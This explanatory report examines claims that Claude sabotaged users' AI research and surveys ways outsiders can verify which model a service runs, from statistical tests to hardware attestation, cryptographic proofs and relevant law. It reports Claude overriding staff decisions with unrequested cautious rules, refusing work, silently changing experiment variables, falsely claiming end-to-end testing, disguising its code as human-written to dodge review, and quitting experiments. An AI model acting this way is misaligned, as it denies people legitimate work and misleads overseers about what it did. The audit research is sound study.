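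The 1.6-fold speed-up is a firmer result because anyone with both versions of the code could measure it. It shows that the original code was slower than it needed to be, but not that Claude slowed it on purpose, since a second programmer can often speed up the first one's work.

Claude's apologies are almost useless as evidence that it sabotaged someone's work. Breunig points out that a model will nearly always apologise to an angry user, and suggests pretending to be angry after it has done good work. If it apologises then too, the user can't tell from an apology whether the work was bad.

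Some of the complaints may describe safeguards that Anthropic discloses. One Reddit user wrote that something in the models "refuses" to make things that could compete with them. An open refusal is not secret sabotage, and according to KIberblick, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that harmless machine learning work can trigger one.

### Breunig's explanation

Breunig, who runs an AI company, thinks developers have made their models act on their own so readily that the results can look like sabotage. Users dislike constant questions, so models make assumptions and keep working, and they produce more work than anyone can review. Those assumptions are usually fine for a common task such as building a website, but they often aren't for an unusual experiment.

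He had the problem himself while running novel experiments with Claude. A passing remark could lead it to change several variables before the next run without telling him, and he then had to find the changes and repeat the work. He wrote instructions for it to state a hypothesis, freeze the variables and change one thing at a time, which mostly stopped the silent changes. He had met similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and even with models whose guardrails had been removed.

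His experience is hard to reconcile with sabotage that only Anthropic had trained into Claude, because the same fault appeared in other companies' models and a page of instructions fixed most of it. But he acknowledges that he cannot speak for the other users. Silent changes to an experiment might explain a badly trained image model, but Arbus's overcaution better explains the Keeper logs, in which Claude seems to reverse a decision that the staff had clearly made.

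Ordinary failures can also look bad, and a customer who caught a model in one might well suspect a plot. Anthropic's own list of Mythos 5's shortcomings as a researcher includes claiming to have tested work from end to end when it had not, and trying to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Citing the system card for Mythos 5.2, Kowalski (2026) reports in *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* that the model quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests.

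The evidence from November is weak, but the suspicion that Claude might sabotage a competitor has some basis, which neither Arbus nor Breunig refutes. In the June system card, Anthropic considered the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. It judged Mythos 5 unlikely to have consistent goals of that kind, but thought occasional attempts in unusual circumstances plausible. Its view that Claude would behave much the same at a rival company rested partly on "a few very lightweight assessments", and it admitted that it could monitor customers' use far less well than its own.

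The events of June also give reasons both to trust Anthropic's denial and to doubt it. Anthropic voluntarily revealed the hidden safeguard in its own system card, and it now says in writing that it does not weaken these skills at serving time. It deserves some credit for its record of disclosing such things. But the disclosure led to two days of outrage and an apology, which gives the company more reason to keep quiet next time. Secret weakening at serving time still looks unlikely, because Anthropic would have had to lie outright about a measure that had already embarrassed it, and the known faults of AI agents explain most of the complaints.

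### What only Anthropic could show

So far the accusers have shown that some users got bad work from Claude. If the Keeper logs are accurate, they have also shown that Claude overrode its instructions without saying so. Anthropic has shown that it announced the Fable 5.2 limits in advance and replaced the June safeguard. Outsiders can test some of its other statements more fully than others.

| Anthropic's position | What outsiders could test | What only Anthropic could show |
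|---|---|---|
| It did not train Claude to sabotage work | Whether Claude does worse on AI research than on equally hard work of other kinds | The training data, and which behaviour the training rewarded |
| It does not weaken AI research answers at serving time | Very little, if the weakening is subtle | The prompt, settings and weights behind a disputed session |
| The limits on Fable 5.2 spare ordinary machine learning | How Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 compare on such work | How a version trained without the limits performs, if one exists |
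| Overcaution also affects Opus 5.5 | Whether Opus 5.5 invents similar rules on long tasks | How often this happens across all customers |

Tests may be most useful at the boundary between restricted and ordinary research, because training that holds back one skill could also weaken related ones without Anthropic noticing. Users would then be right that Claude had become worse at their work, even though, as Arbus said, nobody had meant to sabotage it.

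Arbus asked users with complaints to send their session numbers so Anthropic could look up what had happened. As of 28 November, KIberblick knew of no formal company statement beyond his posts and no independent investigation, and neither seems to have appeared by early December. Breunig had seen only screenshots and second-hand accounts. The accusers could publish their full traces, the step-by-step records of their sessions, without Anthropic's help. A full trace would let other people check what the user asked for, what Claude changed and what it reported, but it would not show whether Anthropic had interfered with the model.

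## Can outsiders detect which model is answering?

People outside an AI company usually have only the text that a service returns, and a single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Testers therefore collect many answers and check whether the group resembles the claimed model's output.

A test for model substitution can raise a false alarm about an honest service or miss a real difference. Testers usually fix the false-alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and measure the test's power, the share of real differences it detects. A test with 5% power at that setting is useless, because it flags dishonest services no more often than honest ones.

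Testers can do most with an open-weight model, because they can run their own copy for comparison.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts and settings. If one model wrote both sets, an answer from the service should resemble the copy's answers about as much as those resemble each other. Their measure of this is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

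MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are answers from the trusted copy P, z and z′ are answers from the service Q, k scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average. The score that worked best counts the positions where two answers have the same token. The MMD is zero if P and Q are the same, but with this score it can also be zero for some P and Q that differ.

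Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and an animal. The trusted copy answers "red cat", "red cat" and "red dog". The service answers "blue dog", "blue dog" and "red dog". If k is the share of words that match, the average similarity is 2/3 within each set of answers and 1/3 between the two sets. The estimated MMD is 2/3 + 2/3 − 2 × 1/3, or 2/3.

To see whether chance could explain this, a tester can divide the six answers into two groups of three in every possible way. Two of the ten divisions, including the original, give an MMD of 2/3. Chance would therefore produce a result this large 20% of the time, so six answers are too few to support an accusation.

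Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, ten times each. With that many answers, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting versions of a model that they had compressed or made to watermark its text (leave a hidden statistical pattern in it). It also detected every swap between 13 different models, except for some within Meta's Llama family. For example, it had a 75% chance of detecting a swap between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, in either direction.

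In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, an endpoint being one model as one provider serves it. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and offered four Llama models. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had published. The false-alarm rate was 1%, so chance would account for less than one of the eleven. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. He did the work at Stanford, and the team did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

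Every Perplexity endpoint failed the test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That looks like a substitution, but the provider's settings might also explain it. In the samples that Gao and colleagues printed, Perplexity's answers were unusually alike. All three continued a passage about a book with the same publisher, city and year, while the reference copy's answers varied. The genuine weights could also produce such similar answers if Perplexity had set them to choose words less randomly than the testers requested.

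### Compressed copies and mixtures

In 2025 Cai and colleagues tried this test and five other methods against ways a provider might cut costs, such as compressing the weights or sending only some requests to the cheaper model.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained to recognise writing style | About 50% accuracy at telling compressed copies from originals, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | A family name at best, with no reliable information about size or compression |
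| MMD test | Power below 20% for smaller compressed models; about 5% for larger ones when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy |
| Benchmark scores | Mostly too close to tell compressed copies from originals |
| Comparing exact answers with randomness turned off | No exact match between the services and a local copy on 100 prompts |
| Comparing token probabilities | The strongest signal, but only with a reference copy and a provider that returns the probabilities |

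The style classifier is much better at detecting cruder swaps. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier identified different models about 98% of the time and different sizes of model within one series about 80% of the time. A provider would run a real risk of exposure if it replaced Llama with another company's model, but a much smaller risk if it stored Llama's weights with fewer digits.

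The MMD result is much worse than Gao and colleagues' median of 77.4%. This may be partly because Cai and colleagues tested only 8-bit compression, while the earlier figure also covers watermarks and heavier, 4-bit compression.

Benchmark scores are also hard to interpret if the provider does not disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. A low score could then come from a high temperature or from a weaker model. Comparing exact answers would wrongly flag providers that had not replaced the model, because differences in hardware and software change the wording even when the weights are the same.

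### Honest services that differ

Honest providers can serve the same open-weight model differently. One may use a higher temperature, another may discourage the model from repeating words, and a third may add its own system prompt. They seldom document these choices. A test that assumes one standard setup will wrongly flag honest providers that use another, but if testers relax it enough to accept every reasonable setup, it may no longer detect any substitutions.

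Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, proposed a test to distinguish partial substitution from an unusual setting. They reasoned that an unusual setting shifts all of a service's answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds a few answers that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The test therefore corrects for the general shift and counts the unlikely answers that remain.

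It first runs each returned answer through a local copy of the claimed model, which gives the probability of every token. The less probable a token was, the higher its surprisal, defined as the negative logarithm of its probability. Each answer then gets a score:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ is the model's average surprisal at that position, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. A typical answer scores about zero.

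Suppose that at each of ten points in an answer, the genuine model would choose a common word 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time. It would use one rare word on average. An answer with four rare words gets a score of (4 − 1)/√(10 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.2. That score is suspicious but doesn't prove the model was replaced, since the genuine model would use four or more rare words in about 1.3% of its answers, or two or three out of 200.

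The test next finds the temperature that brings the sum of all the answers' scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 honest setups and chose a number that each setup would exceed in at most 5% of audits. In the versions where they report it, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

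The test's results depend heavily on which honest setups the researchers include. When they left out setups that penalize repetition, the test flagged the official service of Qwen's developer, which was applying such a penalty, in 27% of short-answer audits. When they included those setups, the rate fell to 3.5%.

They evaluated the test on 26 apparently honest endpoints that served either Qwen3.8-27B or Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure power, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the genuine one. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests, the provider's default settings and answers of up to 400 tokens.

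| Substitute | Power at 5% substitution | At 10% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are the same older model from two hosts, so the way a substitute is served can affect whether the test detects it. Using 400 requests did not help detect the copy on the developer's platform. A provider that quietly kept serving last year's model might therefore escape detection, although it would save less than one that switched to a much smaller model.

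Mei and colleagues compared tests on short answers, giving two older tests the same range of honest setups. One was Gao and colleagues' MMD test. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where a service's answer ranks among 100 answers from a local copy to the same prompt. With 200 requests, neither detected a 10% substitution at all.

This is the best evidence so far that outsiders can detect partial substitution of an open-weight model, and an audit takes a few minutes on a graphics chip and costs less than 16 cents in fees. But a provider counted as "honest" if its documentation and a short check of its settings revealed nothing unusual, and nobody inspected the weights. If one of the 26 endpoints had been serving a close substitute that the test missed, Mei and colleagues would have counted the miss as a correct pass.

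### How many questions are enough?

The number of answers needed to detect a substitute model depends on how often it responds and how clearly its answers differ from those of the expected model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) asked models for random numbers and coin flips. Models are bad at randomness, and each has its own habits, such as favouring certain digits, so some answers are common from one model and very rare from another.

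If the genuine model never gave such answers, the number of questions needed would be about:

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε · q)

The number of questions a tester needs to detect a substitute model depends on the share of requests that go to the substitute, the share of its answers that give it away, and the acceptable chance of missing it. If the substitute handles 5% of requests and half its answers are revealing, the tester needs about 120 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer. If it handles 1%, the tester needs about 600.

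When the two models differ only slightly in how often they give each answer, no single answer shows which one is responding. The number of questions needed to tell them apart grows with 1/ε², where ε is the size of the difference, so detecting a substitute that handles 1% of requests takes a hundred times as many questions as detecting one that handles 10%.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested a method for detecting substitute models on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. With 80 questions and a substitute handling 30% of requests, the method detected the mixture 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. Those figures exclude 54 of the 272 possible pairs of models, mostly closely related ones, because their answers were too similar.

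They also compared providers that all claimed to serve the same open-weight model, and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute this to differences in compression and in the software that runs the model. A test this sensitive can distinguish almost any two services, so a positive result is poor evidence of cheating.

### Audits of resellers

A customer who buys access to a closed model through another company can compare the answers with those from the developer's own service. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this for ten commercial gateways, which sell access to many companies' models through one account. They asked 55 questions about mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and trained classifiers on features of the official answers, such as correctness and the number of reasoning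 steps.

The classifier recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service as GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered the model, the figure was above 90% at four, but 35% at one and 13% at another. These two may have sent many requests to other models. But a gateway that added instructions or cut answers short could also cause the classifier to misidentify GPT-5's answers, so the 13% figure does not mean that other models wrote the remaining 87%. The bills were easier to check, and one gateway charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

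In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer closed models in places where the developers do not sell them, without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three resellers by comparing the answers with a database of known models' responses, and 11 of the 24 endpoints failed this check.

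They also tested the method on services they had set up themselves, where they knew which model was answering. It wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. At a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure. Eleven failures are therefore strong evidence that something was wrong at many of the endpoints, though the evidence about what was wrong is weaker.

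A detection method matched two endpoints that resellers sold as GPT-5 most closely to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, and a model that small should have done far worse. The method picks the closest match in its database, so the resellers may have been using a model that was not in it.

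Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers at all three resellers matched the right model, but accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's service. The researchers suggest that the resellers had turned off or reduced the model's thinking to save money. If so, customers received the model they had paid for, but it performed much worse, and a test that checked only the model's identity would have missed the problem.

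Scientists who buy access through a reseller may overpay, and they may also report how safely GPT-5 behaves when they have tested a different model. Readers of their paper cannot tell. Audits that compare a reseller's answers with the developer's own can protect customers from resellers, but they cannot show whether the developer has replaced the model.

### Watching a closed model over time

Testers who suspect the developer itself need answers that they saved before the change.

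In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made such monitoring very cheap. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities the service gave for the most likely tokens. These numbers vary a little between requests even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages. In the laboratory, it could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

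The team watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When it asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

This method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the reseller OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs only the output text. With the temperature at zero, a model should always choose its most probable token, but on some prompts two tokens are almost equally probable and rounding differences decide which one appears. Even a small change to the model's weights can break this near-tie, so that one of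 the two tokens stops appearing.

To find such prompts, the researchers sent random short inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one answer. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, three attempts will produce both 75% of the time. The researchers then checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, using a few words a day from each, and found lasting changes at eight. The host Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog. It was now answering requests for an older Mistral model with a newer, larger one.

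Both methods are hard to use on GPT-6 Astra and some recent Claude models because users can't see token probabilities or control randomness. Testers can still save a few hundred ordinary answers and repeat the MMD test later, but that costs more and is more likely to miss a small change.

Tracking also cannot show that the first answers came from the right model. If the developer had replaced the model before tracking began, the tracker would detect no change. The methods described here test the API, so they may miss a change that affects only the chat app.

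### What a detected difference leaves open

None of these tests shows why two services behave differently. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have affected only how the service turned tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. The service that Mei and colleagues flagged most often, in up to 99% of audits, openly documented that it added its own system prompt.

Ordinary changes are common enough that an alarm may be only weak evidence of a secret swap. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If these were spread evenly and at random, an endpoint would have about a 58% chance of at least one in a year. If nearly all of them were harmless updates, and a secret swap would certainly trigger an alarm, then an alarm during the year would raise the estimated probability of a swap from 20% to only about 30%.

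If the answers closely match those of another known model, and several methods agree, a substitution becomes much more likely than a changed setting. But the substitution may still be unintentional. A test of the answers could not have distinguished Anthropic's accidental misrouting in 2025 from a deliberate decision. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised model name and the model that the answers match a "deceptive model claim", but say the term does not establish what the operator intended.

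A pass is not proof of honesty either, partly because a provider that recognises test questions can answer them with the genuine model.

### Changes that affect few people or topics

A general test uses the testers' own accounts and prompts, so it can miss a change that affects other people, such as the apparent switch to GPT-5.5 mini on accounts that OpenAI had restricted. If a company switched the model on one account in a thousand, a team with 20 randomly chosen accounts would have about a 2% chance of including an affected one. A better test would have affected and unaffected users repeatedly send the same prompts at the same time. Any general update would change both sets of answers, so a difference between them would suggest that the company was treating the accounts differently.

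Tests can also miss a change that affects only certain topics. Anthropic expected Fable 5's original hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 200 ordinary requests would have had about a 6% chance of including an affected request. Even then, one odd answer would not have exceeded the limits in Mei and colleagues' test. Prompts made up of Wikipedia fragments, random numbers or the letter "x" would probably never have triggered the safeguard, however many times a tester sent them.

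Testers would have had to ask for help building language models and compare the answers with unrestricted ones. But the safeguard was in place from the day Fable 5 came out, so outsiders had no earlier answers from the model for comparison.

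## What would make a developer's statement checkable?

Outsiders who test a closed model can detect that its answers have changed, but usually can't tell why or which model is answering. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, lists only one check on a provider's honesty that customers can run alone: comparing two sets of answers. Stronger checks require the provider to publish information or give someone inside access.

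### Fixed versions and change logs

The cheapest step is for developers to let customers choose a dated snapshot and to promise never to change its weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer programmers dated snapshots, but app users mostly can't choose one. Customers still have to take the developer's word for what a snapshot contains, but anyone who saved its early answers can test the promise by asking the same questions again. The main cost is keeping old versions running, and developers eventually withdraw them.

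A detailed change log makes such tests far more informative. Without one, an alarm raises the estimated probability of a swap from 20% to only about 30%, given the rate of changes that Chauvin and colleagues found. If a developer logged its harmless changes so thoroughly that only 5% of honest services had an unexplained alarm in a year, an alarm with no matching entry would raise the probability from 20% to about 83%. This works only if the entries are specific, because an entry like "performance improvements" could explain any alarm.

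Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. A user can send the published prompt and a question to the same snapshot through the API, then compare the answers with the app's. A large difference would suggest that the app adds something else, though that could be an ordinary tool or a record of the user's preferences.

### A name on every answer

A developer could also name the model that wrote each answer, next to the answer. Its servers already have this information, so adding the label would take almost no work. An accurate label would have settled the August 2026 dispute over whether GPT-5.5 mini was answering as GPT-5.6 Pro, but users distrusted the label itself.

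A digital signature would help a little. The developer signs the label with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. A signed receipt is still only a statement by the suspect, as Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving which model answered. But the developer could no longer say that a customer had forged the record or misread an undocumented field. If an employee or a server log later contradicted the label, the customer would have proof of a false statement, so signing a label is riskier for the developer than issuing a general denial.

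Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic plans to add an invisible mark to AI text*, reported that Anthropic planned to watermark the output of Claude models released from 2 August 2026. The mark should survive copying and some editing, but perhaps not translation. It might expose a reseller that sells another company's model as Claude, but it would not show whether Anthropic had secretly replaced a model, because Anthropic could put the same mark in the output of any model it chose.

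### An auditor with access

An independent auditor could inspect the weights, the routing rules and the records of which machine answered each request. The public would then rely on the auditor's competence and independence, and the auditor would need a way to confirm that the records were complete.

Auditors can find rare substitutions because they can sample real traffic. If another model answers 0.1% of requests, a random sample of 3,000 requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. The auditor would need about 10,000 requests for the same chance of catching a change that affects 0.03% of them, the share Anthropic expected for Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The sample would also include topics and accounts that outside testers can miss.

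A dishonest developer could falsify its logs, so the auditor should also rerun some of the answers on a trusted copy of the model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this even though models choose words partly at random. If the service records the seed, the number that fixes the random draws, the trusted copy should choose the same tokens except where small rounding differences change the result. According to Song, the method distinguished 4-bit compressed copies from originals almost perfectly. Another method, TOPLOC, stores a compact record of the model's internal calculations, which takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer. Both methods require the model's weights and the full prompt, so an auditor with access to these could use them, but a customer could not.

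No major developer seems to offer a routine audit of which model answers its customers. Outside evaluators test some models before release, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that these evaluators can't confirm that customers get the model they tested. An audit would also raise privacy concerns, because the auditor would be reading people's conversations. The developer could ask users for permission, but it would have to ask after the model had answered. Otherwise, it could give better service to users who had agreed.

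### From fingerprint to signed answer

Attestation replaces some of the trust in an auditor with trust in hardware. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how some providers already use protected machines to keep prompts secret. The same setup could also identify the model if a fingerprint of the weights were added.

1. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one digit of the weights gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find other weights that give the same one.
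2. It publishes this fingerprint with the model's name. Evaluators put the same fingerprint in their reports, so readers know which weights they tested.
3. It publishes the code of the server software and a fingerprint of the finished program. The program checks the weights when it loads them and refuses to run if their fingerprint is wrong.
4. When the protected machine starts, its processor measures the software and signs a certificate listing the results. It signs with a key that traces back to the chip maker.
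5. The user's app compares the certificate with the published fingerprints. If they match, it encrypts the question so that only the program inside the machine can read it.
6. The program runs the model and signs the answer with a key that it created inside the machine. The certificate includes the matching public key, so the app can confirm that this program produced the answer.
7. A public log keeps the certificates, and auditors can later look up what ran on a given day.

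The user can now check the statement that a program with this fingerprint loaded these weights and sent this answer. The user must still trust the chip maker's keys and the machine's resistance to tampering. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's guarantee does not cover physical attacks. This matters because the suspected developer, or a company it hires, has the machine in its own building.

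Protection reduces a chip's output only modestly. Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues in which an H100 chip produced 2.9% less when handling 64 requests at once and 15.4% less when handling one. But the method works only on particular chips and does not cover Google's TPUs, which Anthropic also uses.

Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which serve open-weight models, sell this kind of private inference. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference too, and Anthropic has published research on servers whose trustworthiness can be verified, partly to protect its weights from theft. Private inference keeps prompts secret, but users can check which weights are running only if the certificate covers the weights too.

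Recent failures show how much depends on the software. In November 2026, Phala suffered a breach involving a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, a program inside the protected machine had administrative controls with no password, including one for updating the model's weights. An attacker reached one of these controls through a second bug and ran malicious code. A certificate can still be genuine in such a case, because it identifies the program that started, not what an attacker later made it do. Volunteer reviewers had reported the missing password in August but had not seen how an attacker could exploit it. Miller knew of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

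### Proving the computation

A mathematical proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint, and then proves that those weights produced a given answer. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

A simple check devised by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds shows how someone can verify a huge calculation without repeating it. Suppose a provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C. The checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

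A(Br) = Cr

If each table has 5,000 rows and columns, the ordinary calculation takes 125 billion multiplications and the check takes 75 million. If the calculation uses arithmetic modulo a prime close to 2^64, a wrong C passes with probability about 1 in 2^64. Modern proof systems use related random checks on committed data, so the checker doesn't need to see the weights.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype of such a system. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives secret substitution as one reason for building it. The provider takes about 39 minutes to prepare a commitment that covers roughly 16 million requests. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that one H100 then proves 24 requests together in under four minutes, so users would get the proof some time after the answer.

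The table compares FlashProve with two other systems from the same month. One is FlashProve-Next, which is Song's independent work, not Anthropic's. Solberg (2026) describes the other in *Sable*.

| | FlashProve | Sable | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Proving cost compared with answering | 72 times the GPU time, 94 at heavy load | 41 to 50 times as long | About 103 times as long |
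| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No | By design, but the security proof is incomplete |
| Checks random word choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covers a hidden system prompt | No | No | Yes |

These systems are much faster than earlier ones. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take 18 days. With Sable, a 4,096-token request takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents.

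The proofs cover less than a user might assume. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. By default, Solberg writes, it proves only that one token was the model's most probable next choice. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and neither setting detects when the provider has cut a reply short. Sable covers the whole reply, but about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits only open-weight models.

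Both systems also produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version had the same top-ranked token as the ordinary model at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The provider would have to serve this slightly different model to everyone, or the proof would be about a model that customers don't use.

Song avoids the conversion by letting the service run normally and checking random blocks of the computation afterwards. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is (1 − σ)^k. When half of it is wrong, the chance that 105 checks all miss it is about 1 in 2^105, which is small enough to deter a provider that retries an enormous number of times. But by default the system accepts answers in which just under half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving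 work.

Because proofs are expensive today, Song suggests proving only about 1% of answers, which would still roughly double the computing bill. The provider must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones it has to prove. If it swapped the model for 300 answers, the chance that at least one of them would be checked is about 95%, but if it swapped the model for only one customer's 20 answers, the chance is about 18%.

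Faster methods give weaker guarantees. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) added less than 1% to the provider's running time on LLaMA2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by revealing a few randomly chosen paths through the calculation. Its security argument relies on the substitute behaving differently from the real model, so a close copy would be harder to rule out.

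No developer offers such proofs for its commercial models. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, reported in November that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory had plans to deploy FlashProve.

### What a proof about the weights leaves out

Most of the confirmed complaints about Claude and ChatGPT involved more than the weights. The table shows what a fingerprint of the weights alone would have revealed in some cases.

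| Change | Would the fingerprint reveal it? | What else the proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 mini apparently answering as GPT-5.6 Pro | Yes | Which fingerprint belongs to each name in the menu |
| Claude's compiler fault in 2025 | No | The compiled program |
| Claude Code's lower effort setting | No | The effort setting |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | No | The full text that the tool sent to the model |
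| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, if it altered the prompt | No | The prompt that reached the model |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, if it retrained the model | Yes | Any extra weights added at serving time |

A developer can close much of this gap by committing to the whole configuration. In Song's design, the commitment covers the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, all of which the developer can keep secret. Changing the system prompt would then require a new commitment, which users would see. Separate classifiers and models that summarise the reasoning would need their own commitments. A router would also need one if users wanted to know why their question went to a particular model, and not just which model answered.

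Even a complete commitment shows only that the configuration matches the one the developer registered. If a developer registered, on the day a model came out, an instruction to give poor answers about AI research, every later answer would pass the check, so someone still has to read the hidden parts of the configuration.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, may leave some model changes unreported. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. But the law does not define that phrase, and a new system prompt or a lower effort setting may not count. A company that served an older model under a newer one's name might owe no new report, because it would already have reported on the older model.

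SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The ban could therefore cover a lie about removing a safeguard against biological weapons, but normally not a lie about which model wrote a customer's code. The law protects some whistleblowers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes, but mainly those who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law itself.

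Another California law defines modification more broadly, to include updates that materially change a system's performance. However, according to the summary in Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models*, it requires developers to publish only information about their training data.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on severe harm, and its main duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* pointed out this difference while both were still bills. Secretly making a chatbot weaker would not ordinarily count as a safety incident.

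The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to keep earlier versions of this documentation. Those with the most capable models also agree to send the AI Office reports on serious risks and update them when the risks change. These duties give officials a record of changes, but do not require companies to notify users. The Act's rule on marking AI-generated text does not require a company to name the model either.

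Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it false information. If the Commission formally asked a provider which model had answered certain requests, a false reply would therefore be much riskier for the provider than a false post on X, though the public might never see the reply.

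Consumer law comes closer to covering an ordinary silent change. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content requires a company to tell consumers clearly when it changes a subscription service beyond what is needed to keep the service as agreed. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the company must usually warn them in advance and let them cancel. Secretly moving paying subscribers to a smaller model would probably break these rules, but they don't protect a business that buys the same model through an API.

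The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, even without proof that the company meant to deceive. California also lets consumers sue a business that misrepresents the standard, quality or grade of a service. A subscriber who paid $200 a month for a Pro model and got a mini model under its name would have a plausible complaint. The complaint would be weaker if the subscriber got the Pro model with less reasoning time, unless the company had promised a particular effort level.

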